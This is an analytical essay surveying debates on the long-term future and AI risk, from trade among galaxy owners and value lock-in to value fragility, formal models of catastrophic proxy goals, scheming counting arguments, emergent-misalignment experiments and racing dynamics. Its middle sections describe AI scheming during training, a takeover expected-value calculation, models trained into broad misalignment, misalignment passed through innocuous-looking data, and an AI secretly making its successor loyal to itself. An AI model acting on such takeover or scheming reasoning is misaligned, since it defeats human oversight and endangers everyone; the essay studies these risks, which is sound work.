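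Trade achieves less when everyone wants as many resources as possible for a different purpose. Two groups who each want to fill the galaxies with worship of their own god have little to offer each other. They might do better if they both slightly valued something else. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a million people own one galaxy each. Each person most wants to fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves, but everyone also values a galaxy of flourishing civilisations a thousandth as much.

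Suppose a million people each own one galaxy, and each values a galaxy full of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of civilisations. If they act alone, they will all make copies. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, and is a thousand times better off. With fewer than a thousand people the agreement wouldn't be worth making, and a dictator who owned everything would make copies. This is an argument for distributing power widely. However, each person would do even better by filling their own galaxy with copies while everyone else kept to the agreement, so it would probably need something like taxes to enforce it. The agreement would also fail if people always spent a fixed share of their wealth on shared goals, regardless of how much that spending could achieve.

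The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he would probably have been better off if she had never existed. If people carried out even a few such threats, they could destroy most of the future's value on views that count bad things separately from good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people can prevent such threats, trade could bring about a mostly-great future on all the views they consider except linear ones. They admit that they haven't studied threats in depth, which leaves a large gap in the hopeful part of their argument, and note that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because doing so might encourage threats.

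Concentrated power is another danger, because trade can produce what is truly good only if someone with power wants it. The fewer people who hold power, the less likely that one of them will want it. Majority rule doesn't guarantee a good result either, since a majority could ban something that matters a great deal but that only a minority values.

These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. He later revised this to nearly 10%, and then to 5–10% after studying the arguments more closely. These figures are judgements rather than calculations. An expected value of 8% could mean either that every surviving future is worth 8% of the best possible, or that 8% of them are the best possible and the rest are worthless. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026)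 criticises the assumption that most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best. If many fall in between, people could do a lot of good by improving a future that was never in danger of ending in catastrophe.

### How mistakes could become permanent

A mediocre society would matter less if later generations could always improve it. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains why they might be unable to. It uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when the range of its possible long-run outcomes shrinks sharply. Society can keep changing after that, like a ball that has rolled into a valley but is still moving.

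Past rulers lost control because they died, their successors had other ideas, or rebels and rivals defeated them. AI could remove all these limits. A government that dominated the world could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robot police and soldiers, and store copies of it in many places. It could periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted from their purpose. Leaders could survive indefinitely as digital minds. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Governments could also design new citizens to approve of the regime, so nobody would want to rebel.

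A government with this kind of power could use ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

A permanent AI-enforced constitution requires developers to give an AI exactly the goals they intend and keep those goals stable forever. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers can't choose an AI's goals should doubt that this is possible, though that inability would itself be dangerous. Claims to space may last without such precise control. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

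It is also easier to argue that something will have permanent effects than to know whether they will be good. Leaders who lived for ever might preserve their prejudices, or they might have time to learn from their mistakes. Anyone who wants to improve the distant future has to predict which is more likely.

### Viatopia

In response, MacAskill proposes aiming for a halfway state before choosing a final destination. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) develops this idea, which he defines as a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers climb to look around before choosing a route.

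MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, designing an ideal society and trying to build it. Many past utopias now look horrifying, and he expects today's designs to look no better to our descendants. Another alternative is what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes its modesty but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to make wiser decisions.

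A viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also encourage people to reflect on their values and help better arguments win. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests practical steps such as delaying claims to resources in space and making major new laws expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, an international satellite project, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

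A viatopia has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but still open to change. The two aims conflict, because someone has to enforce the rules that keep options open, and a future tyrant could take over the means of enforcement.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse answered questions about the essays, one reader suggested looking for very good futures that are fairly easy to reach and likely to last, because the essays themselves give reasons to expect humanity to miss a near-best future. Viatopia is already close to this idea. The difference would matter if people could secure a very good future only by giving up the chance of a near-best one. The reader's approach favours securing the very good future, while MacAskill's favours waiting.

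### Futures worse than extinction

Each factor in the product model is between 0 and 1, so the model can't represent futures worse than extinction. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left these out to keep the argument focused. He doesn't think such futures are very unlikely or that people should ignore them.

Including futures worse than extinction could change the result a great deal. Suppose that surviving futures better than extinction are worth 8% of the best future on average, and that the others are as bad as the best is good. If 5% of surviving futures are worse than extinction, the average falls to 2.6%. If 10% are, it falls to −2.8%, making survival worse than extinction on average. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, so an even smaller share of terrible futures could make the average negative. He expects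 people to create misery less often than they miss chances to create something good, and he thinks the worst futures are hard to prevent. Even if he is right about both, the average value of survival still depends on how likely those futures are.

### Whether the scale is right

Measuring a future against the best possible one can also make a wonderful world sound bleak. Moorhouse calls this a "missing mood". A future with a tiny fraction of the best one's value could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

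MacAskill has since proposed a different way of valuing futures in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). It is meant to solve what Forethought calls the monoculture problem, which is that almost all standard theories imply that a universe of endless copies of the single best life would be better than a varied one. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains his view using a map of possible lives that lights up as people live them. The first lives of a given kind brighten their region a lot, but further copies add less and less. The best future lights up the most of the map.

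On this view, filling the galaxies with one perfect experience would be a failure. It's unclear how well common-sense utopia would do. Its many cultures might cover much of the region of human lives, but that region could be a small part of the whole map. Cosmos Institute objects that MacAskill calibrated the map to fit moral intuitions he and his collaborators share, with no independent facts to check it against. Other theories of value have much the same weakness. MacAskill published the new view only eight months after *No Easy Eutopia*, which is a good reason not to trust exact percentages much.

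### Whether markets would be enough

An economist might reply that markets already let people with different values get more of what they want, without anyone choosing a destination for society. Economic theory supports part of this. If markets are competitive and free of failures such as monopoly and pollution, people will trade until nobody can gain without someone else losing. But a world in which one person owns almost everything and billions are poor can meet that condition. Under some further assumptions, markets can reach any such outcome, including the fairest, if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way, so much of the result depends on that redistribution.

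Markets also respond only to people who can pay. Digital minds that are someone's property can't buy their freedom, and people who don't exist yet can't pay for anything. A market wouldn't solve the problem of the million galaxy owners either, because each of them would prefer to let the others pay for the new civilisations.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that self-interest has made humanity much richer, even though few people were aiming for that, and expect it to keep improving people's lives. But they don't think it matches the overall good closely enough to produce a mostly-great future. Self-interest gives people a reason to create digital servants but not happy strangers. Whether that is a serious loss again depends on the moral view. Someone with an easygoing view could be satisfied with markets, redistribution and decent treatment of digital minds.

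## How accurate an AI's values must be, and how accurate training makes them

People who hold these four views disagree mainly about three questions: how accurate an AI's values have to be, how much governments and companies have to coordinate, and how to turn arguments like these into a probability.

Accuracy matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to produce goals that nobody chose. Developers may only need to keep improving their current methods if a rough match with human values is good enough, but even an excellent method could end in disaster if the match must be perfect.

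### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky made the classic argument for value fragility in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued pleasant feelings but didn't care whether they were about anything real might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether that is possible.

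Yudkowsky would welcome a future of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he doesn't expect one to arise by chance. He disagrees with people who expect any clever mind to get bored eventually. He argues that an efficient machine would explore only until more exploring stopped being useful, and would then repeat the best thing it had found. He thinks humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved.

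In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks these examples involve the wrong kind of error, because removing a value completely is a large change and tells us little about small ones. Human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs that learn from photographs almost never do. She once saw one produce a face of neon green goo, but she expects developers could make such failures very rare. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned from many examples probably wouldn't.

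The comparison works better for what an AI learns than for what it does with that knowledge. A program that draws faces is meant to produce typical ones. If it instead searched for the image that a face detector scored highest, it might well find a bizarre pattern that no person would recognise as a face. A very powerful AI looking for the best possible future would be doing something more like that search. Grace also makes an exception for an AI that learns the intended values only well enough to fake them, since its real goals could be almost anything.

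Grace also argues that human values span a range. People would probably still disagree after thinking for as long as they liked, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human. The range of tolerable values may be wider still, because incentives usually keep even very bad people from doing much harm, though Grace expects incentives to work less well on more capable beings. She concludes that pessimists need to show that AI's values won't be close enough to human values, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

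### Why power might magnify a small error

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Joe Carlsmith says he thinks how accurate an AI's values must be depends on how hard it optimizes for them. He imagines systems that try to be helpful, honest and harmless but understand those words slightly oddly. In everyday work they would behave much as their makers intended. An extremely powerful system would search a far larger range of options, including many unlike anything in its training, and might find one that is harmless by its own odd definition but that nobody would accept.

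Ordinary moral theories show the same pattern. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of them to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. After that, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories likewise all imply that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but they have wildly different implications for someone who can rearrange the galaxy. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, might fill it with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty.

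The argument for fearing AI with slightly wrong values may also be an argument for fearing other people. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience for ever, or with living in a convincing simulation. By the standard of Yudkowsky's essay, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. People might come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that needs a defence. He expects that a great many humans, given the same power, would do far better than a machine that wanted only paperclips. If he is right, either small differences in values are less dangerous than the general argument implies, or human differences are smaller than they seem.

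Value fragility is also false for some pairs of goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would fully satisfy another AI that wants at least one. Carlsmith suggests that a little "niceness" in an AI, meaning that it gives some weight to how things go by other people's standards, might have a similar effect.

### Before and after a takeover

An AI with bad values is most dangerous if it takes control, but Carlsmith points out that value fragility doesn't by itself explain why it would try. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about what would happen after a takeover. Whether an AI has a reason to attempt one depends on how much better it expects to do than under human rule, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and whether it objects to the steps required.

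Suppose an AI gives a value of 1 to a successful takeover and 0 to a failed one, and has no objection to the methods involved. If it values a world run by humans at 0.99, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%. If it values that world at 0.01, a chance above 1% is enough. An AI that was certain to succeed would have a reason to try in either case, even though it would gain only 0.01 in the first.

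Accurate values therefore don't remove an AI's incentive to take over when doing so is easy. Even a very virtuous AI might decide that it could run the world better, unless it also objected to ruling without consent. Accuracy matters a great deal when a takeover is difficult, for a reason Yudkowsky's essay doesn't discuss. An AI that wanted paperclips would find a future full of happy people as worthless as people would find one full of paperclips, so it would have a motive to gamble on a takeover. Carlsmith thinks credible promises to share power could reduce this motive, since an AI that expected to get much of what it wanted peacefully would have less to gain from a fight.

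Many people hope that small errors in AIs' values would be less dangerous if there were several AIs and none had full control. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a convincing argument for it. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples and a third wants drawing pins, a bargain among them might produce some of each and nothing that people value.

### A mathematical model of small errors

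*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of value fragility. It models researchers who train an AI, check that its values are close enough to human ones, and then let it reshape the world. The human value function, *f*, scores every possible state of the world. The AI has its own function, *g*, which counts as a proxy for *f* if it passes the check.

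The number *k* represents the AI's optimising power, its ability to bring about the states it prefers. When *k* is zero, the AI changes nothing. As *k* grows without limit, the world becomes almost certain to end up in states that score highly on *g*. The researchers call a proxy "catastrophic" if, in that limit, the expected human value falls to the lowest level possible, wherever the world starts and whatever method of optimisation the AI uses.

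In the simplest version, there is a finite number of states, |*X*|, and every score lies between 0 and 1. The check ensures that *f* and *g* disagree on no more than a fraction β of the states. The theorem applies when people don't value all states equally and don't consider any state perfect. In that case, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/|*X*|.

If β is below 1/|*X*|, the AI can't disagree with people about even one state, so its values are exactly theirs. If β is at least 1/|*X*|, an AI could agree with people about every state except the worst one, which it scores a perfect 1. No other state scores as high, so with enough power the AI will bring about the worst state.

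As an example, Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight on or make it turn. Unnecessary turns slow the trains down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Position of the switches | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
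| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three of the four states, so it passes any check that permits disagreement on a quarter of them. Suppose all four states are equally likely at the start. One simple optimiser multiplies each state's probability by *e*^(*kg*), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The chance of a crash rises from 25% when *k* is 0 (no optimising power) to 31% when *k* is 1, 70% when it is 10, and over 99% when it is 50.

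A quarter is a large error rate, but the limit becomes much stricter as the world gets more complicated. Twenty switches have about a million possible settings, and an AI that is wrong about only one of them could still choose a disaster. With thirty switches, the same is true of one error in about a billion.

In a larger world, the danger may also be hidden at lower levels of power. Suppose people's values for a million states are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the AI agrees about all of them except the worst, which it scores at 1. With the same optimiser, the average value of the outcome to people rises from 0.45 at zero power to 0.87 when *k* is 50, then falls to 0.30 when *k* is 100 and almost 0 when *k* is 150. Researchers who stopped testing at *k* = 50 would see an excellent system that had improved as its power increased.

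People would be safer if they counted more states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about all of those states and also overrate the worst one. If 100,000 of the million states were perfect, the AI would have to be wrong about at least 100,001 of them. (This version of the theorem requires people to give at least three different scores.) The result is only partly reassuring, because the definition of "catastrophic" is strict. Suppose people and the AI both gave the first railway state a score of 1, but the AI also gave the crash a 1. The AI would be indifferent between the two, and the simple optimiser would end in a crash half the time, yet the proxy wouldn't count as catastrophic.

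### How often an AI is wrong and how wrong it is

Counting states makes less sense when things can vary continuously, such as the positions of atoms. For this case, Cross and colleagues let the AI's values differ slightly from human values everywhere, and limit only how often they differ by more than a set amount. However small that amount and frequency are, a catastrophic proxy always exists. They construct one by adding a tall spike to human values at the worst state. The spike is so thin that a random check would almost never find it, but a powerful enough optimiser would.

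These proxies pass because the check limits how often the AI is badly wrong but not how badly wrong it can be. A limit on the size of the error in every state would be much more useful. If the AI's score for a state was never off by more than 0.05, the outcome it scored highest could be at most 0.1 worse for people than the best possible one, because it could overrate the first by at most 0.05 and underrate the second by at most 0.05. But tests can check only a sample of situations, and the states that a superintelligence could bring about may be very different from any that people can test.

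In another version of the model, people care about a list of attributes, such as happiness or freedom, and more of any of them is better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used this version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) to find conditions under which leaving a single attribute out of an AI's goal always leads to catastrophe, which is close to Yudkowsky's original claim. In a 2026 review of the result, Neth thought it insightful but objected that it covered too few kinds of proxy goal. For example, an AI might care about everything people care about but have a simpler idea of how the attributes combine.

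Cross and colleagues took up that suggestion. Their AI values every attribute but may trade them off differently from people. It ends up on the frontier, where nobody can have more of one attribute without less of another. But if people would consider some point on the frontier terrible, some proxy of this kind will lead the AI there. For example, a restaurant might train an AI to care about both how many meals it serves and customer satisfaction. The AI could still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

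How much people lose from this depends on which combinations of the two attributes are possible. Suppose both attributes run from 0 to 1 and people care twice as much about satisfaction as about the number of meals, while the AI has those weights reversed. If the frontier of possible combinations is a quarter circle, the AI's choice gives people 80% of the value they could have had. If it is a straight line between the two extremes, they get only 50%. Worse outcomes are imaginable, but Cross and colleagues think the conditions that allow a total catastrophe in this version are rather unnatural. Knowing what people care about would therefore be real progress, though it wouldn't guarantee a good result.

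### Limiting how hard an AI optimises

All these theorems concern whether a bad proxy exists. None of them shows that training is likely to find one, and an AI is unlikely to learn the thin spike in the continuous proof by accident. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. To estimate the likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over the values that training might produce, and their model doesn't contain one. The theorems also describe what happens as optimising power grows without limit. A real system could stop well short of that because it lacks the power or because its designers built it to stop.

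One design of the second kind is a quantilizer, which Taylor introduced in 2016. An ordinary optimiser takes the action it rates highest, while a *q*-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of possible actions. In the million-state world, an ordinary optimiser would always pick the one disastrous state. A quantilizer with *q* set at 1% would choose among the 10,000 states it rated highest, so its chance of picking the disaster would be 1 in 10,000. The average human value would be about 0.895, compared with 0.9 for the best available state.

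More generally, if a fraction ε of the options are disastrous, the chance of choosing one is at most ε/*q*. The method works well when disasters are rare and good options are common. It wouldn't make the railway safe, because a quantilizer choosing from the top half of four options would still cause a crash half the time. Small risks also add up. After 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

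A quantilizer gives up some ability in return for safety. If only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, an AI that picked at random from the top 1% would almost certainly miss it. Its owners would be tempted to lower *q*, the fraction it picks from, which would bring back the danger. Carlsmith similarly asks whether anyone should want a future that is less than fully optimised, since that seems to mean a worse one. Less optimisation makes sense for people who doubt that they have given the AI the right target.

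### Counting possible goals

Some people try to estimate the odds that training will produce particular values with a counting argument, in which an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities are of that kind. Carlsmith gave a well-known version in a report on scheming, where an AI behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve it, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, which concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility because so many routes lead to it.

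Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that modern AI can't work. In one experiment they cite, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers for the rest. If the counting argument were sound, we would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on every other pair.

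Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on anything new. These networks lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds. They scored below 53% on new cases, where guessing would score 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. This is a good reason not to read the theorems of Cross and colleagues as forecasts. A disastrous set of values could be very similar to a good one, and training might still avoid it.

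Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two points on the edge, 1/2 if it means choosing the line's midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the midpoint anywhere inside the circle. No answer is correct until someone specifies how the line was drawn. The share of possible goals that are friendly likewise depends on how someone lists the goals.

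From this, Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That is much too confident, because defeating one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare. Matthew Barnett agreed in a comment that counting arguments are weak, but thought developers might accidentally reward dishonest systems over honest ones. Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Someone knows only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be odd to feel sure that Bob didn't eat Chinese food, even if the same kind of reasoning had led to a wrong guess about how he spends his weekends.

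A more technical reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted networks instead of rules. In a later discussion of their essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting networks amounts to favouring simple rules. A simple rule leaves many of a network's internal settings free to vary, so many different networks follow it. Counting networks therefore predicts that they will learn to add, but it doesn't predict that they will be friendly, because once an AI is clever enough to scheme, good behaviour in training is compatible with every goal.

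Another participant thought this still proved too much. Developers trained one AI to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the AI learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, even though countless other strange rules would also have fitted the new examples. But this AI didn't know it was in training, so the result may not apply to one that does. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments would be negligible evidence of doom if scheming weren't a serious possibility for other reasons.

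Counting possible goals is most useful when there is no other evidence. It can justify taking the possibility of bad goals seriously, but not being nearly certain that an AI will have them. Carlsmith says he would happily focus on it less if people had good evidence about which goals training favours, and experiments have begun to provide some.

### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Teaching a model one bad habit can make it behave badly in other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave models extra training on writing computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved.

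Other training data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of its answers that were misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adding a pattern of internal activity that they had taken from the original model and linked to honesty. This raised the honesty score to as much as 79.4%, above its original level, but at least 20.8% of answers were still misaligned.

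The damage seems to depend on something the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small part of a model's internal activity that represents a kind of character. When researchers blocked that part throughout the harmful training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, and the model's answers didn't become less coherent. Adding it to a model that had never had the harmful training made that model broadly misaligned too, and adding more of it increased the misalignment. To check whether blocking had only disrupted the model's usual role as an assistant, the researchers repeated the test while leaving that role alone, and the rate was still 0%.

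Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs of a model's earlier learning in how it became misaligned. The misalignment was broad but uneven, and they could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the harmful training. They tried several training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but none clearly did.

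These results give optimists some comfort. If bad training makes a model act like a familiar kind of villain, then its values aren't a random draw from all possible goals, and researchers may be able to find and remove the villain. Mechanize's essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have no evidence for their central claim that AI will have alien preferences, and a villain from human fiction is hardly alien. But the results also support the pessimists' claim that developers don't choose what a model learns, because the people who trained these models on bad code weren't trying to teach them opinions about slavery.

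Checking the training data may not prevent such surprises, because data can make a model misaligned even when a reader would see nothing wrong with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code that covers murder). Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

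The exact rates in this research deserve some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark published in November 2026, cites evidence that the measured rate for the same answers changes substantially depending on the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. A model damaged by training may also give bad answers because it has become less competent. The benchmark therefore tests eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

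### What models learn from reading about AI

A model's first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, consists mostly of predicting text from the internet. Much of the writing about AI on the internet describes it lying, rebelling or killing everyone. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), changing only the text about AI in the training data. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

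The researchers then asked each model what it would do in 4,174 imagined situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers' intentions. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether what the models learned would generalize to situations the documents didn't cover.

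| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and it helped just as much in situations the documents hadn't covered. The benefit also lasted through later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit came from adding the documents in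 the last tenth of pretraining, and scores on tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

After the further training, the model that had read extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train to avoid it. If so, developers can't assume that bad examples always do lasting harm, or that a model's behaviour before its final training predicts its behaviour afterwards.

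This is encouraging if Grace is right. Changing 1% of the text removed about four-fifths of the misaligned choices, and developers could combine this change with the methods they already use. The result also suggests that models learn a general idea of how an AI should behave, which people would need to aim at a region of good values instead of listing every value in advance.

Yudkowsky would object that choosing the right answer shows only that a model knows what people want to hear. That objection is weaker for models this small, which probably can't plan a deception, than for a superintelligence. But even a sincere model could have the flaw that Cross and colleagues describe. The test measures how often a model makes the wrong choice but not how serious the errors are, so 9% could mean many mild errors or a few terrible ones. People could live with many mild errors, especially if they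 could keep correcting them, but a single terrible one might be disastrous if a very powerful AI sought it out.

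## How much coordination a good outcome needs, and whether it can be had

Finding and correcting an AI's errors takes time, and a company that stops to do it may fall behind one that doesn't. If training usually produces decent values, companies need little extra time, and their rivals' choices hardly matter. If it doesn't, they may need years, and would need their rivals to wait too.

### What each view asks for

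Narayanan and Kapoor call for the least coordination, because they expect ordinary regulation to be enough, and a country can regulate its own companies without other countries' agreement. One ordinary tool is liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to sue. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. He wants the government to require technical testing of the most advanced models, somewhat as it does for aircraft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Amodei, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability isn't enough on its own.

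Karnofsky's hopes depend more on caution by the leading companies. A company that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety without losing its place. But the leads are short. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that China usually trails them by a year or less.

The AI Futures Project thinks alignment will take years, so it wants the United States and China to negotiate a slowdown. Yudkowsky and Soares want a verified halt everywhere, because they think any developer who builds a superintelligence will kill everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a perfect halt would only give people time, and that they would still have to agree on how to share power and resources afterwards.

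Amodei's position has moved towards more coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He still opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

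### Estimates of the risk at different levels of effort

Greenblatt (2025) estimates how much these differences in effort matter. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* describes five situations, in decreasing order of political will. In Plan A, a strong international agreement gives researchers years to work on safety. In Plan B, the US government helps American companies get far enough ahead to spend time on safety. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead to work on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and little support from managers, tries to get useful safety research out of the AIs and prepares to hand the work over to systems that are plausibly safe. In Plan E, hardly anyone is trying. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

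In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to. He puts it at 50% if companies do only as much safety work as normal commercial incentives encourage, and at 20% given the safety work they do now. He also thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had years to work than with a mediocre team in a hurry.

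These numbers are judgements, and part of the gap between them may exist because a world that could negotiate Plan A would be more competent in general. Still, both men think a lot of the risk depends on effort, and much of the improvement they describe doesn't require a treaty. Alexander's estimate drops from 50% to 20% because of work that companies already do. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the people inside AI companies matter most. Yudkowsky would reject the whole comparison, since he thinks anything short of a halt leads to the same disaster.

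### Why developers race

Even developers who agree that a slowdown would be better may not slow down. Suppose two companies or countries must each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets an outcome worth 10. If only one races and nothing goes wrong, it gets 15 and the other gets 3. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 9. But if either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows the average results for two levels of this risk.

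| What the developers do | If racing has a 10% chance of catastrophe | If racing has a 40% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races and the other slows down | 13.5 for the racer, 2.7 for the other | 9 for the racer, 1.8 for the other |
| Both race | 8.1 each | 5.4 each |

When the danger is 40%, a developer does best by doing what the other does. If the other slows down, slowing down yields 10 and racing yields 9. If the other races, racing yields 5.4 and slowing down yields 1.8. Slowing down therefore makes sense only for a developer that is at least 78% sure the other will slow down too. Two developers that both want a joint slowdown could still end up racing if each is only 70% sure of this.

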